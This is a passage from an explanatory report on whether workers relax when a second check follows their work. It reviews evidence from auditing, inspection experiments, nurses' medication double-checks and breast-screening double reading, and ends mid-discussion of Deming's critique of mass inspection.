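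Accountability research mainly tests the effect of having to justify one's work, which should encourage care. A second reviewer can also correct mistakes, and knowing this may make people less careful. Evidence that accountability helps therefore does not show how people behave when they must justify their work and a reviewer can also correct it.

### Auditors and their reviewers

Staff auditors record their tests and evidence in working papers, knowing that a more senior colleague will review the papers before the firm gives its opinion on a company's accounts.

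Reviewers miss many errors. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) note in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* that reviewers in earlier research rarely found more than 50% of the errors that experimenters had planted. If a reviewer catches half of all errors, preparers would have to make twice as many to cancel the benefit. But experiments with planted errors measure only how well reviewers find errors, not whether preparers leave more errors of their own because they expect a review.

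Gold and colleagues examined whether auditors' willingness to report an error they discover after the review depends on the office's attitude to errors, the type of error, and who made it. An auditor in this position knows that the review missed the error and can either report it or stay silent. Insurance researchers make a related distinction between taking less care before an accident and deciding whether to file a claim afterwards. An audit office that punishes mistakes harshly may get more careful work but hear about fewer of the errors the review misses.

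Regulators also inspect some audits after firms have completed them. These inspections give auditors a reason to take care but little protection against their mistakes, since they come too late to correct the opinion before investors see it. The American Accounting Association's *What Happens When Auditors Plan for the Inspector, Not the Risk?* describes an experiment that tested whether 182 experienced auditors would change the hours they planned to spend on an account when they thought regulators were more likely to inspect it.

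Moving time to an account that inspectors are likely to examine could make the whole audit worse. If an auditor with 100 hours moves 10 of them to that account, the other accounts together get 10 fewer hours. An investigator who looked only at the inspected account would see more care, even if the auditor had taken the time from an account with a greater risk of error.

Neither experiment compared the errors preparers leave when they expect a review with those they leave when they don't. So the low catch rates show that it would be risky for an audit firm if its staff took less care when expecting a review, but not that staff actually do this.

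### What decides whether people relax or take more care?

The effort model can include both the safety net and the consequences of being caught. Let L be the average cost to the worker of an error that nobody checks for. Let B be the cost to the worker when the reviewer returns an error, and let r be the share of caught errors that the reviewer returns to the right person. If the catch rate is c, the average cost of an error to the worker becomes

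(1 − c)L + crB

This is greater than L only if rB is greater than L, in which case the worker has a reason to take more care than before. If rB is smaller than L, the worker has a reason to relax. The catch rate affects how much workers change their level of care, but not whether they take more or less. For a seat belt, r is zero, so this model predicts only that drivers will relax.

Suppose that one in 20 wrong decisions by the first-line reviewer eventually leads to a complaint, which takes the reviewer 10 hours to deal with. An error then costs the reviewer half an hour on average. The agency adds a second reviewer who catches 60% of errors, and correcting and explaining a returned file takes 1.5 hours. With the exponential curve used earlier, the upstream error rate is inversely proportional to the cost of an error:

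| Caught errors returned to their author | Average cost of an error to the author | Upstream error rate | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 hours | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 0.43 hours | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| One third | 0.5 hours | 4% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.92 hours | 2.2% | 0.9% |

If the second reviewer corrects every caught error without returning any to the first-line reviewer, the benefit disappears. If the second reviewer returns a third of them, the first-line reviewer works as carefully as before. If the second reviewer returns 80%, fewer wrong decisions go out than the agency expected, and Evans's f is about 0.3. The numbers are invented, and real workers do not calculate their effort this precisely, but the example shows how two agencies with equally good reviewers could get opposite results.

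Sharing the blame makes the first-line reviewer more likely to relax. If the second reviewer takes half the blame for every error that both people miss, the agency has to return about 44% of caught errors, instead of a third, to keep the first-line reviewer equally careful.

A worker who cares about applicants may also have more reason to relax than one who cares only about blame. Every escaped error troubles the first worker, even if no one traces it, so L is higher for that worker. A good second reviewer removes much of that worry. The first worker may still be more careful than the second after relaxing.

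The direction of the change therefore depends partly on whether the organisation can identify who made each error. Identification is often incomplete. In a team experiment by Sonntag and Zizzo (2018), participants could see each member's output, but they knew that on average only half of the outputs reflected what the member had put in. A second reviewer has a similar difficulty if a wrong decision could have come from either careless reading or a mistake in the applicant's records.

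When reviewers return a file to the worker who made the error, that worker has a reason to change and can see what to do differently. A monthly report that the office made 40 mistakes gives no individual much reason to change, even if the reviewers know who made each one.

People also need to know what counts as an error. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, studied a related problem in a laboratory experiment on cheating. Participants privately saw the result of a random draw and reported it, and higher numbers earned more money. A person or a machine might then verify the report, with a penalty for lying. When the verification rules were clear, people cheated by similar amounts whether a person or a machine did the checking. When a machine checked by unclear rules, they cheated more than when its rules were clear, and tended either to be completely honest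 or to claim the maximum. This suggests that a vague check can be a poor deterrent. However, cheating differs from carelessness, and every participant faced some chance of verification, so the experiment does not show that checking itself improved anyone's behaviour.

Tetlock found that people think harder when they do not know their audience's views. Clear standards are compatible with this finding if staff know how the second reviewer will judge a decision but not which decision the reviewer would prefer. US intelligence agencies have standards of this kind. According to Tetlock and Mellers, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. An analyst can meet all of these requirements and still reach a conclusion that the reviewer dislikes.

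It also helps if the consequences reach the worker before the decision is released. Having a file returned the next morning is a minor but likely consequence. A complaint may be more serious, but it may arrive a year later or never, and many people who are wrongly refused will not appeal. Evans thought that drivers respond more to a likely fine than to a remote chance of death, and the same may be true of office workers. Correcting the error before release also spares the applicant a wrong decision.

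Making the consequences much harsher is a less promising way to encourage care. Hall (2015), a review of research on workplace accountability, cites the suggestion that too much accountability can be as harmful as too little. Staff who fear being caught may hide mistakes or avoid difficult cases. Rewarding good results also has problems. According to Tetlock and Mellers, managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, and they shifted the timing of shipments to make earnings rise steadily. A first-line reviewer whose bonus depended on having few files returned could pick the easy ones, or ask the second reviewer what to decide before submitting the rest.

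At the housing agency, the first-line reviewer is the easiest person to hold accountable, because each decision has one author and can be sent straight back to that person. An error caused by the score the operator chose looks like an ordinary bad recommendation unless someone compares many files. The developer is the hardest to hold accountable, because a second reviewer may correct the same fault in 50 applications without realising that the software caused it, and the developer will hear nothing. If the developer knows that a second person reads every decision but gets no feedback, they have more reason to relax than the first-line reviewer or the operator.

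## Do first inspectors relax when they know a second inspection will follow?

Few experiments have tested whether people inspect less carefully when they expect someone to repeat the inspection. Where researchers reported the first inspector's results separately, first inspectors worked about as hard as people who inspected alone. People were more likely to relax when they inspected second and could see what the first inspector had marked, or when two people monitored the same system at the same time.

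Research on social loafing gives some reason to expect first inspectors to relax too, because the two inspectors duplicate each other's work and nobody may be able to tell who contributed what. But people may work harder than usual if they think their partner is weak, which psychologists call *social compensation*. Cymek predicted that first inspectors would relax only if the second inspector could not see their results.

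### An early experiment on document checking

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied how a person's position in a chain of checks affects their work. According to Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, students looked for 12 planted errors in transcripts, either alone or believing that a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a faculty member and a student had checked before them or would check after them. Students working alone made fewer errors than those who believed they had a backup. The difference was smaller when the experimenters could identify each student's work.

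This comparison combines students who went first with students who went second, so it does not show that expecting a later check made anyone careless. Cymek's separate result is that students who went second spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one. The students who checked second could therefore account for most or all of the overall loss.

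### Trainee inspectors

Bertović tested the first inspector's role directly in a study of non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a component without damaging it. The 29 participants, 23 trainee inspectors and six researchers, examined 20 ultrasonic images of a copper canister designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. They had to find and measure 37 possible flaws. Everyone did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would do the same task after them. Bertović varied which came first.

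Participants missed about one flaw on average, whether they worked alone or expected a second inspector. They measured about five flaws wrongly when working alone and about six when expecting a second inspector, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This makes a collapse in effort unlikely, but 29 people are too few to rule out a modest change. Suppose the difference between a person's two scores had a standard deviation of three measuring errors. The experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of 1.6 errors, but less than a 50% chance of detecting an increase of one. If the increase from five to six was real, measuring errors rose by 20%. A second inspector who caught 60% of them would still leave 52% fewer errors than one inspector working alone, instead of the expected 60%.

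The experiment could also have missed a drop in effort, because Bertović compared only how many flaws people found and measured correctly, not how long they searched. Nearly everyone found nearly all the flaws, so some participants may have tried less hard without missing any more of them. Bertović adds that people who did the task twice may have recognised the images and approached both sessions in the same way, regardless of the instructions.

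### Simulated mammograms

Cymek measured effort as well as results, and assigned each participant to inspect alone, first or second. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. The images were blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much of each image they searched and for how long. Only 10% of the 320 images contained a target. The frame around the images turned yellow and then pink if participants took too long, but they could keep searching.

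The first experiment had 60 participants, and second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. Cymek told the pairs that only their combined result would count. The second experiment had 57 participants, and first inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. In both experiments, the partners' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

| Measure | Marks visible to second inspector? | Alone | First | Second | Pair combined |
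|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image area searched | No | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Image area searched | Yes | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Seconds per image | No | 8.0 | similar | similar | 15.3 |
| Seconds per image | Yes | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found out of nine | No | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Targets found out of nine | Yes | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms per session | No | 1.6 | similar | similar | 3.0 |
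| False alarms per session | Yes | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Each quarter of the session contained nine targets. The blinded figures for targets are averages over all four quarters, and the other figures cover only the last quarter.

In the blinded experiment, people working first, second and alone did not differ significantly on any measure. First inspectors found slightly more targets than people working alone. Average search time fell from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last, and the three groups sped up at about the same rate. If expecting a second inspection had gradually made people careless, the first inspectors should have sped up more than the others.

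Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Given their individual scores, first and second inspectors would together have found about 73% if their misses were completely independent, so the pairs lost very little by overlooking the same targets. However, pairs also raised more false alarms.

The second inspectors found 46% of the targets by themselves, so the pair would have done slightly better than a person working alone even if the first inspector had found nothing. When a second inspector repeats the whole task with full effort, the pair cannot do worse than one careful person, however much the first inspector relaxes. The housing agency has less protection because its second reviewer does not repeat the developer's tests.

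First inspectors who knew that their partner would see their marks spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that expecting someone to evaluate their work may have prevented loafing and also encouraged extra effort.

First inspectors also raised more than twice as many false alarms as people working alone, though the difference could easily be chance. If it was real, they may have marked doubtful spots more freely because the second inspector could remove the marks. They would then have searched more carefully for targets but relied on the second inspector to remove false alarms.

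Cymek planned for enough participants to detect large differences between groups, so the study could have missed a small relaxation. However, first inspectors did at least as well as people working alone on every measure except false alarms, so the results don't suggest that a larger study would find one.

In two earlier experiments, published in 2022 as *Sequential human redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey also found no loafing by first inspectors. Participants checked product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. According to Cymek's summary, first inspectors checked as thoroughly as people working alone, whether or not their decisions went to a partner.

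### When the second inspector can see the first one's work

In the same chemical-plant experiments, second inspectors also worked normally if they could not see the earlier decisions. When they saw the decisions of a highly reliable partner, they checked far less and missed more defects. They did not spend the time they saved on their other task, for which they alone were responsible. Pairs still checked more products and found more defects than people working alone, so the second inspectors' relaxation removed only part of the benefit of the extra check.

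This effect was weaker with the simulated mammograms. Second inspectors saw scripted marks that identified every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. They spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors did. Compared with people working alone, they did not spend significantly less time, and they found almost as many of the unmarked targets. Cymek suggests that the chemical-plant participants relaxed more because other tasks competed for their attention.

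Some of the second inspectors in the mammogram experiment seem to have known that they were doing less. When asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether they had tried as hard as they would have alone, first inspectors averaged 6.1 and second inspectors averaged 5.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign that people had chosen a quicker way of checking.

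The partner's reliability seems to be an important part of the explanation. In another experiment, Bertović gave 55 people the same ultrasonic images along with a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector. The report contained 13 errors: three missing flaws, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Bertović told some participants that the earlier inspector had long experience, expecting them to check less carefully, but this made no detectable difference. On average, participants found flaws that the report had missed and removed false alarms, but they made as many measuring errors as it contained. Most rated their own performance above the earlier inspector's, so they had probably noticed the mistakes and stopped relying on the report. No group worked alone, so the experiment cannot show whether participants tried harder than usual.

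The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* also tested only second inspectors, who were students checking a robot's work. The evidence that they missed more defects than students working alone is somewhat weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time by the usual two-sided test. Scores also varied more among the students who checked the robot's work, so a few who missed most of the defects may account for much of the gap.

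When Lijo led AI reviewers to believe that drafts were more reliable than they were, the reviewers made about seven fewer lookups per draft. They corrected every wrong figure that a lookup exposed, so their extra misses came entirely from checking less. The students following the robot, by contrast, seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

Blinding should help if second inspectors rely too much on the first inspector, but its effect on final results is less clear. In Cymek's experiments, pairs found about 70% of the targets in the last quarter with blinding and 67% without it. These were separate experiments with different participants, so such a small gap is only weak evidence that blinding helped.

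*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data from real screening of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where two readers examined each woman's mammograms. If the first reader recommended calling a woman back for further tests, the second was more likely to agree when they could see that recommendation. When the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision, the overall odds of a recall were about 8% lower, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. There was no clear difference in how many cancers the readers detected. A smaller Dutch study that Cymek cites found that blinding marginally increased detection but also led to slightly more false alarms.

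In screening, seeing the first reader's decision makes the second reader more likely to follow it, even when it leads to an unnecessary recall. Second readers may be working just as hard, since a reader can study an image closely and still give weight to a colleague's opinion. These figures also don't measure whether first readers behaved differently because a second reading would follow.

Second readers may also trust some first readers more than others, so how often they catch a mistake can depend on who or what made it, as well as on how hard it is to see. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed cases after either another radiologist or an AI system had read them. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

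### Two people monitoring at the same time

The clearest evidence of relaxation comes from people who share a task at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Half believed they were solely responsible for this check, and half shared it with a partner sitting nearby. The experimenters told the pairs that only their joint performance would count.

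People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while each member of a pair checked 85. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone gradually checked more and members of a pair checked less. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 different decisions on average, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

Averages reported by Cymek and colleagues suggest that loafing cancelled about half the benefit of a second person, although they conclude that it can cancel all of it. If both members of a pair had checked as often as a person working alone, and had chosen independently which decisions to check, at least one of them would have checked about 137 decisions. The second person should therefore have added about 25 checked decisions, but added only about 13. With only nine pairs, the true loss could be much higher or lower.

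Cymek's later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two people in a pair did no better than one person working alone.

Other pairs in those experiments expected to receive individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, found about as many failures each, and did better as a team. Nobody received feedback during the task, so the improvement came from expecting it rather than from learning about mistakes. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had tested a similar remedy with 46 participants in three groups. According to Bertović, people who shared the monitoring did less of it and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, but the loss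 was smaller if they expected individual feedback.

These results are good evidence that people relax when they share responsibility, and that making individual work visible can prevent it. They also show how a second person can bring no net gain, because both people in these pairs relaxed. If only one had relaxed, the pair would still have had the other's full effort. The results are not evidence that first inspectors relax when they know a second inspection will follow, since neither person was upstream of the other.

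### Why might first inspectors keep working?

One explanation is that people put effort into shared work only if they think it will make a difference. A second inspector who has repeatedly seen a partner mark targets correctly may conclude that there is little left to find. A first inspector starts with unchecked images and does not know how good the partner will be.

The difficulty of the task may matter too. In the simulated mammograms, one person found only about 40% of the targets, so a second person's help was useful but could not replace the first person's work. In the monitoring task, one diligent person could check almost everything. But an easy task does not seem to be enough to make first inspectors loaf. Bertović's participants found nearly all the flaws when working alone, yet they did not noticeably relax when they expected a second inspector.

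A heavy workload does not explain why some people relax, since first inspectors in the 2022 chemical-plant experiments had two other tasks and still checked normally. Anonymity alone does not explain it either. First inspectors in the blinded mammogram experiment did not relax, even though they expected only a joint evaluation, like the people who relaxed when they shared monitoring.

Working at the same time may encourage people to relax, because each can assume the other is looking. But the monitoring and inspection experiments also differed in other ways, including what people had to look for and how often they found it, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

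### What can an hour in a laboratory miss?

Similar participants, in laboratory sessions of similar length, did less when they shared monitoring or followed a reliable inspector. The laboratory setting therefore did not always stop people from relaxing, which makes the results for first inspectors more convincing.

Even so, people who know researchers are studying them may be unusually careful. Bertović describes an earlier study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally finish much sooner, because they feared their superiors would judge them. Once the researchers promised anonymity, the inspectors worked much as they usually did. If participants working alone and first inspectors are both unusually careful, the difference between them will be smaller than it would be at work.

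Bertović made the participants anonymous for this reason. Inspectors normally sign their reports, so anonymity should have made loafing easier. But the participants took part alongside classmates or colleagues, and may have worked hard to avoid letting the group down.

The tasks were also unfamiliar to the participants. The trainee inspectors had never analysed this kind of data and may have seen the experiment as a chance to learn. Cymek's participants came from a university pool and had no professional routine for finding letters in noise. Experienced inspectors probably have more precautions they could drop, such as a second look at a doubtful area, and probably know which ones a colleague is likely to repeat.

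Cymek paid participants 20 euros, and missing a target letter E harmed nobody. In the effort model, people relax because a later check reduces the consequences they face for errors, but these participants faced almost none to begin with. They probably worked because they wanted to follow the instructions or do well, and expecting a partner may not have changed that. A second inspection offers more reassurance to professional inspectors who worry about missing a cancer or a cracked component.

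Short sessions are a further limitation, because trust can take time to develop. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper's preferred explanation is that reviewers had grown used to good code and inspected it less, though some of the change may have been a reasonable response to better evidence of the code's quality. The researchers behind the circuit-board experiment also say, in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that people tend to lose more motivation in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Both sources are about people who check earlier work, but first inspectors might also change with experience.

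First inspectors had little chance to relax in the experiments, because they learned nothing about the second inspector, who usually did not exist. Second inspectors who could see earlier results had most of a session to learn that their partner was reliable. Some of the difference between first and second inspectors may therefore reflect what the experimenters let each of them find out. The housing agency's first-line reviewer could learn from returned files how many mistakes the second reviewer catches, but no first inspector in Bertović's or Cymek's experiments ever saw a partner catch a mistake.

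## What do double checks in hospitals and other workplaces show?

Many nurses have double-checked medicines throughout their careers, so they have had years to learn how much a second person catches. Most studies of double-checking count the errors that remain after the second check, so they cannot show whether the first nurse took less care. A recent simulation measured first checkers separately, and less experienced nurses found fewer errors in that role than when they checked alone.

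### Medication rounds in a children's hospital

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Johanna Westbrook, a health services researcher in Sydney, summarises her team's study of 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Trained observers recorded how the nurses prepared and checked 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the records with the patients' charts. The team counted any departure from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except mistakes of timing. By this broad definition, there were about 72 errors per 100 doses among the medicines that required a double check.

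Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse primed the second by sharing details such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checked doses in this group had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89). The margin of error ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the checks could have reduced the odds by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, a small group for comparison.

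The researchers counted errors in the doses that nurses actually gave, so their count excluded any extra mistakes that the second nurse caught. To include those, observers would have had to record whether each dose was correct when the second nurse arrived. Even that might not be enough, because nurses who skipped a check still worked under the double-checking rule. If the rule had made them less careful by habit, they would have made more mistakes on doses both with and without a check.

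For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a check, and they asked for 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the unchecked doses, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.71. Independence cannot explain the lower error rate, because only seven of the voluntary checks were independent.

Selection might explain it. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose carefully. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and other recorded factors, but careful and hurried nurses may differ in ways that observers do not record. Selection could also make the checks look less effective than they were. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more checks, and if they asked mainly about doses they found difficult, the figures may understate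 how many errors the checks prevented.

Voluntary checks may also work better. A nurse who doubts a calculation can ask a colleague to look at it, whereas a nurse following a rule may have no particular doubt to mention. If so, making voluntary checks compulsory could remove this advantage.

### Do independent checks work better?

In the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. Most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or investigate whether nurses did it, so the review does not show whether a properly independent check would help.

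Some simulations suggest that a second person can help catch certain errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes one in which emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated adult patient with sepsis. With double-checking, nurses detected a wrong vial every time, compared with 54% of the time with single-checking. They detected an error in a weight-based dose 33% of the time with double-checking and 9% with single-checking. Two people still missed the dosing error in most cases, perhaps because finding it required more than comparing a label with an order.

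The review by McMullan and colleagues found no advantage for two-person checks outside health care, but only five of its nine studies concerned aviation or chemical manufacturing. The other four were psychology experiments.

In a simulation of railway control, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 participants work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Participants did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Interruptions made no detectable difference.

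This experiment compared two kinds of pairs, so it does not show whether either did better than one person. It also does not show why collaboration was worse. One partner may have relied on the other's effort, or both may have worked hard and talked each other into the same mistake.

On hospital wards, nurses may fail to check medicines independently for reasons other than trust in the first nurse. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, found that second checks were largely performative and that the nurse giving the medicine led the other through the details. It attributes this to a lack of time, poor coordination and how the checking nurses saw the risk.

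### A trial that measured first checkers

Westbrook's team later ran a randomised simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave medicines under single-checking and under independent double-checking. The researchers planted errors in the sets of medicines and randomised the sets and the order of the two conditions.

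Overall, double-checking found 77.7% of the errors and single-checking found 66.3%. The benefit was limited to nurses with at least five years' experience:

| Clinical experience | Single-checking | Independent double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The drop among less experienced nurses could easily be due to chance. But the researchers also found that these nurses' error detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

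If they found 73% alone, this implies that they found about 58% as first checkers. The second check raised the total to 67%, so it caught only about a fifth of what the first had missed. At that catch rate, using the break-even formula given earlier, a rise of just over a quarter in missed errors would cancel the benefit. Here, the share that the first checker missed rose by more than half, from 27% to about 42%. This reconstruction is rough because the percentages may come from analyses with different adjustments.

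This result is the best evidence of upstream relaxation among the studies of double-checking. It differs from the laboratory experiments by Bertović and Cymek, in which first inspectors did not noticeably relax. Nurses may have learned to rely on a second check over months or years at work, while a student looking for letters in a simulated mammogram has had no chance to learn this.

Other explanations are possible. Nurses told the researchers that independent double-checking wasn't feasible on busy wards and didn't reflect their usual practice. Less experienced nurses may have missed errors because they were concentrating on an unfamiliar procedure. If nurses could decide who went first, those who took that role may have differed from the rest. The comparison was also a secondary analysis, so it needs repeating.

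In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook attributes the decline to social loafing and says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, since double-checking found more errors overall than single-checking did. It is more useful for finding out whether people relaxed than for deciding whether a hospital should keep the second check, which requires the combined figure.

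### What nurses say about relying on a colleague

Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors at a hospital in northern England and then interviewed 40 health professionals. The reports showed that errors got through despite double-checking. Most interviewees thought double-checking was inconsistent. Reduced responsibility was one of four main themes, along with deference to authority, automatic processing and lack of time.

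In *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication*, 29 intensive care nurses discussed checking in four focus groups. One predicted, "If it is a single check, I would be a lot more vigilant", which suggests that a nurse might prepare a medicine less carefully when a colleague will check it. Another described the checker's side, saying they would not question a dose much if the patient was not theirs. This checker feels that the dose is somebody else's responsibility.

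Taylor, Middleton-Green and colleagues (2015), in *Hospice nurses' views on single nurse administration of controlled drugs*, interviewed ten nurses at two hospices. One hospice already let nurses give controlled drugs alone, and the other was considering it. Three nurses at the second hospice thought they were more likely to act automatically when a colleague was present. One expected to be "more zealous" about checking alone, but had not yet tried it there. The interviewers were managers from the other hospice, and nurses might hesitate to tell a manager that a new policy would make them careless.

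A survey gives some idea of how common these attitudes are. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, received answers from 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals:

| Statement | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is reassuring to know that a colleague will check dangerous drugs I prepared | 95% |
| I am particularly vigilant when a drug requires a double check | 66% |
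| A double check means sharing responsibility | 49% |
| Some colleagues rely too much on the second person | 30% |
| I sometimes rely too much on the second person | 15% |

Nearly every nurse felt reassured, but this does not show that they took less care. Two thirds also said that a required check made them more vigilant, because they took it as a sign that the drug was dangerous. A double-checking rule could therefore make nurses more careful by warning them of a danger, or less careful by making them feel protected.

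Nurses were twice as likely to report overreliance in colleagues as in themselves. Some may have been unaware of their own overreliance or unwilling to admit it, but one careless colleague can also lead many nurses to agree with the statement about others. Neither statement specifies whether the person relying on a partner was preparing the medicine or checking it.

In *Nurses' attitudes to single checking medications* (2007), nurses surveyed 18 months after their hospital dropped the second check said they felt more confident and more accountable. The hospital had also trained them, tested their competence and written a manual, any of which could have had that effect. *Nurses' attitudes toward the single checking of medications* reports a similar sense of accountability among 299 nurses at a hospital that had used single-checking for over a decade.

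These accounts are good evidence that some nurses feel less responsible when they share a check, but weak evidence of how many extra mistakes follow, because people can misjudge how carefully they work. A nurse who feels more accountable when working alone might still make just as many errors, with no second person to catch them.

Comparisons of error reports provide little evidence on whether double-checking reduces errors. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that recorded five medication errors in seven months of double-checking and four in the same months of the next year, under single-checking. With so few reports, the true error rate under single-checking could have been anywhere from a quarter of the earlier rate to almost triple it. The evaluation of 4,417 children in intensive care discussed earlier was much larger, but it also relied on errors that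 staff reported. With one nurse checking instead of two, fewer mistakes may be noticed and reported, so reports could stay level even if real errors increased.

Halligan (2025) describes a five-year research programme in Britain, begun in January 2025, that aims to develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines and to find out whether fewer double checks would save money without harming more patients. The researchers also plan to observe double checks and measure how often medication errors occur during them.

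### Counting errors before the second check

Breast screening programmes come closer to the necessary measurement because they record each reader's opinion separately. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reading increased cancers detected by 13%, but also led to 530 more recalls of women without cancer.

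The study uses "single reading" for the first readers' results, but a second reading always followed in this programme. If that made the first readers less careful, a reader working alone would have found more than 616 cancers, and adding a second reader would have gained fewer than 82. Suppose the first readers found 5% fewer cancers than they would have found alone. A lone reader would then have found about 648, and a second reader would have added only about 50. If the first readers found 12% fewer, a second reader would have added none. The Dutch figures contain no evidence that this happened, but they are compatible with it.

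Comparing first readers with second readers doesn't solve the problem. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* examined screening of 401,682 women at 22 English centres. First readers recalled about 8% more women than second readers, both among women attending for the first time (9.57% versus 8.86%) and at later screenings (3.90% versus 3.61%).

First readers may recall women more freely because they expect a colleague to remove unnecessary recalls. Cymek's first inspectors may have marked doubtful spots more freely for a similar reason. But the gap could also reflect which staff read first. Second readers knew that someone else had also examined the images, so their results are weak evidence of how people perform when working alone.

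In Scotland, the second reader's behaviour explains at least some of the differences. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* analysed 83,265 examinations in which the second reader could look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less likely to agree with one who had less. This is a case of second readers trusting earlier work, rather than first readers taking less care because someone will check theirs.

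For pharmacy dispensing, ECRI gives an example in which a check catches 95% of errors and reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. The calculation assumes that dispensers make no more errors when they expect a check. Even if they made twice as many, the final error rate would be only 0.5%.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* includes evidence that staff skipped bedside checks of blood transfusions because too few people were available. A colleague who prepares the blood expecting a bedside check may be relying on one that is skipped on the busiest shifts.

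The field studies therefore give good reason to doubt that a required second check works as well on a ward as it does in theory. They cannot show how often the first worker was less careful because a check was expected, since none of them compared that person's errors at handover with and without an expected check. The nurses' trial made a similar comparison in a simulation, and its result gives reason to suspect that less experienced staff are less careful when they expect a check. It does not show how common this is on real wards or whether it happens in other kinds of work.

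## Does removing final inspection improve the work before it?

If people take less care because they expect a check, they should take more care once the check is gone. Many factories have cut back final inspection since the 1980s, and some software companies have disbanded their testing teams. But organisations that remove a check usually change other things at the same time, so better work afterwards does not show that people became more careful.

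### Deming's case against mass inspection

The best-known critic of final inspection was W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950. In his 1980s book *Out of the Crisis*, he told managers to stop depending on mass inspection and build quality into the product. According to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, he summed up the old practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape".

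Deming's main objection was that inspection comes too late. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes him as writing that "the quality, good or bad, is already in the product". A factory that makes 1,000 radios and throws out 50 has still paid to make all 1,000.

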